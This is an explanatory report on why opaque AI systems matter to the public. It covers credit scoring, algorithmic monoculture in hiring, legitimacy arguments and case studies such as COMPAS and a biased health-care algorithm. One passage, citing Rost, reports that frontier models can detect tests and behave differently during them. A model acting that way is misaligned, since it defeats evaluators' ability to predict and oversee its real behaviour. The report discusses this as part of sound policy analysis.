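# The public interest in interpreting opaque AI systems

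## What makes a deployed AI system opaque

An AI system is opaque when the people who need to follow its reasons for an output cannot, whether they are borrowers a bank has turned down, doctors, regulators, or the engineers who built the system. Most AI in use today consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs, and researchers also use the word for the work of increasing it. That work costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy, so it helps to know exactly what people cannot see and why.

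### Two ways to score a borrower

Not all learned systems are opaque. Lenders and hospitals use risk scores, which *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) defines as models that people use by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) trained a risk score on the records of 150,000 borrowers to estimate the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The whole score fits in five lines. The example below applies it to an invented applicant.

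| Item | Points | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | Aged 40 | 0 |
| Share of revolving credit limit in use | 10 × the share (rounded to one decimal, capped at 1.5) | 60% | 6 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 | Nine | 1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 | One mortgage | −1 |
| Any past payment 30 or more days late | +9 | One | 9 |
| Total | | | 15 |

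A short key converts the total into a risk: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25. Her risk is therefore 26.8%. A lender who accepts risks of up to 10% would flag her, along with everyone else with 10 points or more.

She can check all this on the back of the refusal letter. If the late payment is a clerical error, correcting it lowers her score to 6 points and her risk to 2.8%. If it is real, paying off her cards lowers her score to 9 points, which also carries a 2.8% risk. She can also object that being 52 would have lowered her score by two points, and that a single point separates a 2.8% risk from a 14% one. To reach the 90% line, a borrower must be under 52 and have no mortgage, eight or more credit lines, a past late payment, and balances around 150% of the limit or higher.

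The points did come out of a computer, though. Chi and Birbil's program searched the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set with the highest "net benefit", added up over a range of cut-offs. At a cut-off *p* the formula is

(defaulters flagged − good borrowers flagged × *p*/(1 − *p*)) ÷ all borrowers

so at a 10% cut-off, wrongly flagging nine good borrowers cancels out catching one defaulter. Chi and Birbil prove that this search is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding the card takes heavy computation and using it takes a pencil. (They offer this particular card to show how the method works, and not as evidence of its accuracy.)

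*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the neural network that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses to predict which customers would default after an increase in their credit limit. Its inputs go far beyond the five facts above and include 291 items, such as credit-bureau scores and average spending, plus the customer's transactions. The system converts each transaction into short codes for its direction, size band, date and description. A network with 330 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training, condenses the transaction history into a list of numbers. A second network combines that list with the 291 items to give one score.

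A single unit of such a network works roughly like the scorecard, multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results. The total then passes through a simple function, and the result becomes one of many inputs to the next layer. Nubank's network has 24 layers. Researchers call the numbers passed between layers activations. Unlike the lines of the scorecard, which have names such as age or mortgage, activations have no names because nobody chose what they should stand for.

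Suppose the applicant obtained all 330 million weights and did one multiplication a second without stopping. Using each weight once would take her about ten years. The network uses each weight roughly once per code and accepts up to 2,048 codes per customer, so calculating her score by hand could take something like 20,000 years, and the result would still not give her a reason for the score.

### How many people this touches

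Nubank's computers take about five hours each day to score the bank's whole customer base in one market, more than 100 million people. Other banks are building similar systems. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models at the British firm Revolut, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, for tasks that include credit scoring and fraud detection. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the training data covered 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The number of people the models now judge could be quite different, since the published results come from offline tests.

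*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. This count does not measure how many patients the devices have affected.

The figures for people who choose to use a learned system are better. In early December 2026, OpenAI said its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them were paying. The numbers come by way of Bloomberg and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

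### Secrecy, lack of knowledge, complexity

There is more than one reason the applicant can't follow the network's score. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information technology, distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and a complexity that comes with machine learning itself. The distinction is useful mainly because a remedy for one does little for the others.

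Secrecy can hide even the simplest system. If a bank locked the five-line card in a drawer, the applicant would know as little about it as about any network. Disclosure would solve this, and Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *The Tyranny of Data?*, suggested laws to force it, though they expected corporate and government interests to stand in the way. Revolut's models are an example of such interests. Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative improvements because they consider absolute figures commercially sensitive, so an outsider can learn that the models beat their predecessors but not how often they are wrong. Secrecy is sometimes defensible, since a fraud filter is easy to evade when everybody knows its rules. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) allows that in some cases removing secrecy is undesirable.

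Some opacity comes from the reader's lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read code or statistical models, so full disclosure does not help them understand the system. As a remedy, Lepri and colleagues propose better education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises a similar three-part scheme by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in which judges and governments call in specialists.

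Complexity is the hardest kind of opacity to overcome, because it affects specialists too. Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", a phrase quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025). If Nubank published every weight and paid a panel of experts to study them, the applicant would probably still not get her reason. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

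ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from a US policy group, compares language models with WordNet, a word database from 1995. People entered every link in WordNet by hand, so anyone can look up why "car" and "automobile" belong together. A language model learns its links from trillions of words of text and stores them on top of one another in the same numbers. It learns far more links than people could ever enter. This mass of associations makes the model both useful and opaque, so tidier engineering would not fix the opacity. Interpretability research might help, either by finding readable models that do the job well enough or by developing ways to inspect the unreadable ones.

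The line between lack of knowledge and complexity is less clear than the scheme suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a system in principle but cannot in practice, because it has too many weights for anyone to go through. This is a different problem from a calculation that has no equivalent in human terms. Research that found a faster way to read the weights would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

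Rost, who builds on Burrell, points out that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can often detect when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. Even an evaluator with the weights and training logs may therefore be unable to predict what the model will do in ordinary use. Rost also offers a broader hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases, that disclosure becomes less effective as systems outgrow their overseers. The point about tests doesn't depend on those ratings.

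### Ways of finding out

The methods for learning about a system differ most in how much access they need.

Outside testing, also called black-box testing, requires the least access because the tester judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. For example, a tester could send a credit model thousands of invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's age, and compare the scores. Such testing can reveal error rates and patterns of treatment, but not the reasons behind them. Rost notes that evaluations can show that a model has some ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testing also cannot rule out a bias that no tester thought to look for.

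An after-the-fact explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque model's output. Many such methods only require running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, and they produce a list of the inputs that seem to have mattered most. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an image classifier that misclassified a husky as a wolf. An explanation method called LIME highlighted the snow in the background as the cause. Such an explanation is useful, but it comes from outside the model and may not match what the model did.

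Language models, unlike credit models, can write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is the easiest of these accounts to follow, because a reader needs only the text, provided the company shows it. But the text is also output from the same model, and nothing in the way the model works guarantees that the written steps match those of its calculation.

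Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal calculations to find what they represent and do. It requires the network's weights and activations, which only the owner has for most commercial systems. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers usually break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. By their demanding standard, researchers understand a network's decisions when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They say the field still has far to go. A related practice, called internal or white-box monitoring, checks a system by reading its activations while it runs, and mostly produces warnings rather than explanations.

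An interpretable model, like the scorecard, has a form simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. Anyone with a copy can read the actual reasons for its output directly, without a second method to explain them. Someone has to choose this kind of model before the system is built, because turning Nubank's network into a scorecard afterwards would mean replacing it.

Other writers use these words differently. Broniatowski, writing for the US standards agency NIST, uses "explanation" for how a mechanism produced an output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the person who must act on it. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is irregular fuel flow and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. Most usefully for this report, Broniatowski presses designers to ask for whom a system is interpretable. An account that satisfies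 an engineer can give a borrower nothing to act on.

### What understanding costs

Scorecards are easy to follow, but no scorecard exists for some tasks, such as writing a letter or translating a contract. Decisions that start from a table of facts, such as lending, can be made with either a scorecard or a more opaque model. Choosing between them involves the first of the two trade-offs this reference examines, accuracy against explanation within one system.

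Lepri and colleagues wrote that interpretable models "might yield lower accuracy". Chi and Birbil report that their scoring method is competitive with other simple methods, including logistic regression and decision trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the system's developers, states that over the last year large neural networks have become the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized tables. They displaced gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and which nobody works by hand either. Since both methods are opaque, this result does not show how far behind a good scorecard would be.

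Nubank's network improved on the bank's earlier boosted-tree model by 1.25% in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Nubank also doesn't publish the starting level, but if it had been 80%, the gain would take it to 81%. Braithwaite and colleagues put this at three times the usual gain from a successful upgrade, and across 100 million customers a small improvement in ranking affects a lot of loans. The change also made the model harder to read. Many of the old model's inputs were quantities that an analyst had defined and named, and the bank found that it could drop 90% of those the network had made redundant.

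The second trade-off is between interpretability and capability, meaning the difficulty and range of tasks a system can complete, across the whole field. Research on the two competes for money, skilled people and time, and capability has an advantage because a company can train and sell a model that nobody understands. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is among those who want interpretability to catch up before models become much more powerful. However, Sharkey and colleagues count better training methods among the possible benefits of understanding networks, so some of a company's spending on interpretability could also improve capability.

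## Arguments that opacity is a public matter, and objections to them

To argue that a bank's inability to explain its own credit model is a public matter, somebody has to show that people outside the bank have a stake in the model and would be better off if anyone understood it. Otherwise the problem may seem private, because the bank chose the model and takes the loss when borrowers default. The stake is fairly easy to show, but the benefit of understanding is harder to show because outside testing can already answer many of the questions outsiders have.

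### When every employer makes the same mistake

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. They mention a common worry that such an algorithm could lock some applicants out of a whole market. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Many institutions use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes.
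2. A good applicant who fails at one of them will therefore probably fail at the others.
3. Failing everywhere harms a person far more than failing once.
4. No institution can see this happening from its own records.
5. So someone outside these institutions should examine the models they share.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and a million good applicants apply to all ten. If the errors are independent, an applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten is one in ten billion, so it will almost certainly happen to nobody. If all ten employers use the same model, the chance is 10%, and 100,000 people are rejected everywhere. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and so is the total of one million wrongful rejections. But independent errors affect about 65% of applicants, while the single model's errors all fall on the same 10%.

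Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) developed a measure of this in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divide the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more clustering than chance would produce, and the example above gives a billion. In their experiments, failures generally clustered more when models shared training data. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and on one set of image tasks failures clustered most among models trained from scratch. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found that failing everywhere was more common than chance would produce in every dataset they examined.

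*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position compares their play with that of people already in the job. The vendor reuses the results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can affect later applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The paper also reanalyses an older experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, assuming independence accurately predicted how many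 applicants would be rejected everywhere they applied.

However, these are counts of rejections, not mistakes, and nobody knows how many of the 4% would have done the jobs well. The vendor's models also didn't shut anyone out completely. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them.

Buying models from different vendors may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This overlap was greater among more accurate models. In a simulation, twenty employers each ranked CVs with a randomly chosen model and interviewed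 the top quarter. About 20% of the CVs got no interview from any employer, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of such agreement by comparing ten newer models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The share of invented applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, when the share was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the overall rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want, but the gap between age groups is harder to defend.

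The ten-employer example wrongly assumes that every employer hires whoever clears a fixed pass mark, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Real employers have a limited number of jobs to fill. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether the firms share one ranking or use ninety, because a firm that misses its first choice takes the next person on its list. Independent errors only affect which ten people miss out. Creel, who worked on both of the Bommasani papers, argues that only applicants whom the software passes on to a human have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the others also had a chance before the screening, and that a recruiter's glance often does little for someone who doesn't get the job.

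They also doubt that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials. A shared model could even make discrimination easier to find, because every outcome comes from one ranking. Kim and colleagues offer some support from a simulated market with fixed vacancies. When all firms used one model, the applicants who found work got employers they liked better. Applicants also gained less from sending many applications. Sending thirty instead of one doubled an applicant's chances under one model, compared with a sevenfold increase under random rankings.

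This reply is strong for hiring but weaker where nobody is waiting to take the rejected person's place. A bank that refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend the money to somebody else, and when hospitals share a model that misses a certain kind of tumour, no other patient benefits.

Even where the argument works, it supports scrutiny in general rather than interpretation specifically. Ten employers who shared the five-line scorecard from the previous section would also reject the same people, even though everyone could read the scorecard. All the findings above came from systems' outputs. The pymetrics study needed access to records the vendor could have kept secret, but the researchers never had to follow a model's calculation. Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to one stage of post-training by testing snapshots that one developer had published from different points in the process.

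Shared errors are therefore a reason for interpretability only if outside testing would miss the fault that causes them. Testing might miss a fault that appears only on inputs no tester thought to try, or one in a model that can detect tests and behaves differently during them. Such a fault is more serious when institutions share a model, because it affects all of them at once.

### Costs that fall on other people

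The people who failed everywhere in the pymetrics data had neither built the models nor bought them. Economists call a cost that lands on outsiders in this way an externality, and it leads to a more general argument:

1. Understanding a model costs its maker or its buyer money.
2. Much of the benefit goes to people who are neither.
3. Firms pay for understanding only as far as they benefit themselves.
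4. So they buy less of it than it is worth to everyone together.

In an invented example, investigating a credit model would cost £1 million. It would uncover a fault that costs the bank £300,000 in lost business and costs wrongly refused borrowers £2 million. The investigation is worth having, but a bank that looks only at its own accounts won't pay for it.

One objection is that firms already have good reason to look for faults, since a bank that refuses good borrowers loses their interest payments and an employer that refuses good applicants ends up with worse staff. This is true when a firm makes many such errors, but an employer with many applicants loses almost nothing by missing one good one, who may lose a great deal. The average pymetrics position, for example, drew 2,404 applications. A single firm also sees only its own rejections, and Bone and colleagues conclude that individual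 firms can hardly identify a bias they share with others. They want regulators to run standard audits that compare firms.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that firms can also harm one another. In their model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other, using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If the errors in rankings meet two conditions, there is always some such algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two would make better hires overall if both used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the second firm picks from the same ranking with the top name removed, so it inherits the ranking's mistakes instead of adding a second opinion.

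The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds this loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers who all used one randomly chosen model made worse hires than employers who used a mixture. But the best hires came from using each company's newest model, and those models were accurate and fairly alike in their errors.

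A bigger difficulty for the argument is that "understanding" also includes audits and published error rates. The market will supply too few of these for the same reason that it supplies too little interpretability research, if it does, and they may be cheaper. The shortage may even be less severe for interpretability than for audits, because interpretability can help a company train better models. The argument makes a good case for some public remedy, such as compulsory audits, liability for harm or public funding, but not for funding interpretability in particular.

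### Reasons that the powerful owe

Suppose the bank's model made no mistakes at all. Several philosophers hold that the public could still have a complaint, because its concern is with power as well as with errors. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions that use learned systems to allocate loans, benefits or public attention have power over people.
2. Such power is legitimate only if the people under it can tell that it follows proper rules and that the right people hold it.
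3. They can tell only if the institution can explain how it decides.
4. An institution that relies on an opaque system often cannot explain this.
5. So its use of the system is not legitimate, even if the decisions are good ones.

The second premise is what Lazar (2022) calls the publicity requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of the constables can back up a claim to authority. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any, because authority depends partly on other people being able to recognise it.

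*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) starts instead from the individual. It argues that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to decision-makers and to adjust their conduct to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that they did not choose to join. Opacity threatens it and explanations protect it. Vredenburgh argues that the burden of providing explanations is tolerable, so people have a moral right to them, whether or not any law grants one. For example, the borrower with the scorecard knew that paying off her cards would lower her risk score, and she could object to losing out for being under 52. She could not have done either if Nubank's network of 330 million weights had scored her.

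People may disagree about what counts as a good enough reason for using a model. A bank might justify its model by saying that it predicts defaults well, while the applicant thinks it wrong to judge her by other people's behaviour. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, observes that reasonable people will always disagree about such systems. He draws on the idea of public reason from political philosophy to argue that decision-makers should justify their systems by principles that everyone subject to them could reasonably accept, rather than by values that only some people share.

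These accounts require different kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's right would require the bank to tell the applicant which rule it applied to her and what caused the result. Lazar's duty is owed mainly to the political community, and an institution can usually meet it by being able to explain its decision system as a whole to a reasonably competent citizen. That takes much less than interpreting a neural network. The bank could say what the model predicts, who approved it, what data went in and how to appeal, and it could test pairs of similar applicants to check that it treats like cases alike. Yet Lazar also wants the powerful to follow clear rules that people can know in advance. A bank that lends by scorecard can publish its rule, but publishing a neural network's weights would not give anyone a rule to follow.

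Other philosophers reject the argument. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Their argument covers the version of the right based on public reason. A summary from MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, describes a general right to an explanation as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also denies that legitimacy requires explainable AI in medicine.

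The third premise is probably the weakest. Most people cannot explain how a lift works, and they rely on an inspector to say that it is safe. A bank's customers could rely in the same way on an auditor who has tested the credit model. But a lift inspector understands lifts, whereas no auditor can follow the model's calculation. How much this difference matters depends on how much an auditor can establish by testing, so the argument from legitimacy depends on the same question as the argument from shared errors.

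### Human decisions are opaque too

A loan officer may say she rejected an applicant because of "unstable income", but nobody can check whether that was her real reason, and she may not know herself. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes a 2019 observation by Zerilli and colleagues that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If society accepts such unreliable explanations from loan officers, judges and doctors, demanding more of a machine looks like a double standard.

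The objection is right that people are opaque too. It also matters in practice, because refusing to use an opaque model often means leaving the decision to an opaque person who makes worse decisions.

Still, a stated reason can be useful even when it doesn't accurately describe how the person decided. Once the officer has written "unstable income", her manager can compare it with the file, the applicant can bring payslips, and the next applicant with the same income can ask for the same treatment, so the reason works as a commitment. A bank could also bind itself to stated reasons for a model's decisions, but it would first need a way to tell whether those reasons fit what the model does.

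AI systems also differ from human decision-makers in scale. Loan officers disagree with one another, so a borrower whom one of them dislikes can try elsewhere. Lazar contrasts this with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that informs decisions about pretrial detention in the United States. The head of the company behind it could shift decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness, which no individual judge could do. The double-standard objection is therefore less convincing for a system that half a market shares than for one that a single small institution uses.

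### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

A more direct objection is that patients need a treatment or diagnostic model to work, and careful trials can show that it does without explaining how. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works. London concluded that if a less accurate model puts patients at greater risk, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

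Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. They reply that a model's benefit to patients also depends on the doctor, who has to read its output, decide whether to believe it and act, and a lot can go wrong in that process. Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests that people sometimes reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. This is more common among experts, and when the program seems opaque to the person using it. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate but opaque one.

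They add that doctors do not always want maximum accuracy. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted a tool that would only point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised measurements.

This reply is good, but it accepts London's standard, which is to judge a model by what happens to patients. The two sides disagree about whether accuracy on test data is a fair guide to that. A trial comparing the health of patients whose doctors used each kind of model would settle the matter for that use. If patients did better with the opaque model, Hatherley and colleagues would have little left to object to.

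If opaque AI were treated like drugs, developers would not have to explain their models, but they would have to test them far more than most do now, which defenders of opaque AI may not welcome. A manufacturer today has to run controlled trials before selling a new drug, and doctors report side effects afterwards. A company can also retrain its model next month, whereas aspirin stays the same molecule.

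### Is interpretability the right thing to ask for?

Some critics share the public's worries about these systems but think interpretability is a poor way to address them. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or well-founded predictions, and that they would often do better to pursue that directly. For example, anyone can read on the scorecard that a mortgage takes a point off a borrower's risk score, but finding out whether this puts some ethnic group at a disadvantage requires comparing results across groups.

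The pymetrics study supports Krishnan's side. The games contain no overt information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. This gap passes the usual US test, under which no group's rate should fall below four fifths of the highest. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. They found this by simple counting, and inspecting the inputs would probably have missed it. Counting has limits too. About 60% of the applicants had no race on record, and the researchers had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated theirs. Where nobody can measure the outcome, or the failure is so rare that nobody has seen it yet, an imperfect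 proxy may be the only evidence available.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll argues that talk of unknowable black boxes can become an excuse for not governing them. People choose a piece of software's goals and data and decide that it is fit for use, so a regulator can ask them to justify each choice without following the calculation. Nobody can follow Nubank's network by hand, for example, but the bank knows what it built the network to predict and how it tested the results. A supervisor who waits for a full explanation of the weights before asking about these choices misses useful information and gains nothing by waiting.

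Kroll's point is a strong argument against delay, but it applies better to a credit model than to a frontier model because it relies on the developer knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose to test it against. Lazar notes that nobody knows why such models acquire some of their abilities, or can predict which abilities will come with greater size. Developers are still accountable for choosing to release these models, but they have less evidence for judging whether a model is fit for use.

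Finally, seeing inside a system does not give anyone the power to change it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made this objection to transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). An applicant may learn exactly why a model rejected her but have nobody to appeal to. *Beyond transparency*, an article on algorithms in government, goes further and argues that common forms of explanation can leave the public dependent on experts and officials. It proposes designing explanations so that the public can scrutinise those in charge and assign responsibility.

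The pymetrics study, for example, was conducted under a non-disclosure agreement that protects company information, and its results are broken down by type of occupation. A Black applicant who reads it can learn that about one position in ten put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but not whether she applied to one of them.

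## Documented cases of harm involving opaque systems

The public's need for interpretability depends partly on whether outside testing misses faults that hurt people, and real failures provide some evidence. The five cases below are among the best documented, though the amount of demonstrated harm varies widely. The important details in each case are who was exposed, what kept the fault hidden, who found it, and whether looking inside the system would have revealed it sooner.

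### COMPAS: a secret sum

The COMPAS score used in many US courts rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the pretrial scores to later arrests and counted the errors, treating a medium or high score as "higher risk".

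| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. The score's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*. According to ProPublica's summary, the company argued that the test was equally predictive for both groups, which the last row roughly supports.

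Both sides were right about their own rows, because simple arithmetic connects the four. If *p* is the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of higher-risk scores that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders with a low score, then

share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Even if COMPAS had treated the groups identically on the company's measure, with *v* at 61% and *m* at 35% for both, 44% of Black non-reoffenders and 27% of white ones would still have received higher-risk scores because the groups' arrest rates differed. A court cannot determine which kind of equality it should want by reading the formula. The exact percentages deserve some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year datasets.

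The formula seems simple. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) quotes the company's documentation, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of breaking supervision rules. The borrower's scorecard has the same form, but here the company keeps the weights secret.

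As a result, outsiders have argued for years about basic facts. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 questionnaire items, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of those items play no part in the risk score. To work out the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history to add points. The documentation implies that these lowest scores lie on a straight line, but they followed a curve. Northpointe's later reply suggested that it may have transformed age nonlinearly.

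Rudin and colleagues argue that this undermines another of ProPublica's findings, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors. They say the adjustment assumed a straight-line relationship with age. ProPublica's published table instead sorts people into three age bands, though bands that wide also fit a curved relationship poorly. The error counts above don't depend on the adjustment.

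Wisconsin's highest court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of 11 years, six of them in confinement. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the accuracy of his score because its workings were a trade secret.

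Eric Loomis lost his challenge to the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the majority of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his report. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with each score, including that the maker withholds the weights and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

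The lawyers in the case disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had turned down a brief from Northpointe on the tool's history and accuracy.

Loomis's case doesn't show that COMPAS lengthened anyone's sentence. Studies of courts that introduced such scores have so far found modest effects at most, and judges often override them. Publishing the formula would have settled the disputes about age, gender and the number of inputs almost immediately, but finding the unequal error rates required following what defendants did next. No one needed interpretability research to read the formula, which is a sum of five terms, or to replace it, since other researchers have matched its accuracy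 with models a judge could memorise.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems buy algorithms to identify patients with complex needs, who then get extra help. Such algorithms affect millions of patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

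The algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost, and its users treated cost as a measure of how ill the patients were. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one gets regular treatment costing $10,000 a year, while the other has poorer access to care and gets treatment costing $6,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less help. This happened more often to Black patients because they had less access to care.

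A developer who tested only how well the model predicted cost would have found nothing wrong, and a model that predicted cost better could have kept the bias. A full explanation of the model's calculation might also have shown a sensible way to forecast bills. The harm came from the choice to predict cost, which somebody at the company had made deliberately, so Kroll's advice to question developers about such choices fits this case well. The researchers needed patients' health records to find and measure the bias.

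The 17.7% and 46.5% describe who gets a place. They don't show how many patients became sicker because they missed one.

### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. According to the national data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator without a lawful basis from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations, including keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until 2020.

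About 583,000 households received the Dutch childcare benefit, according to a 2020 investigation report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A risk-scoring model could reach that many households, though it singled out far fewer. In the wider scandal, officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. Harsh repayment rules and officials' own suspicions caused much of the harm, and it is hard to say how much began with a model's score.

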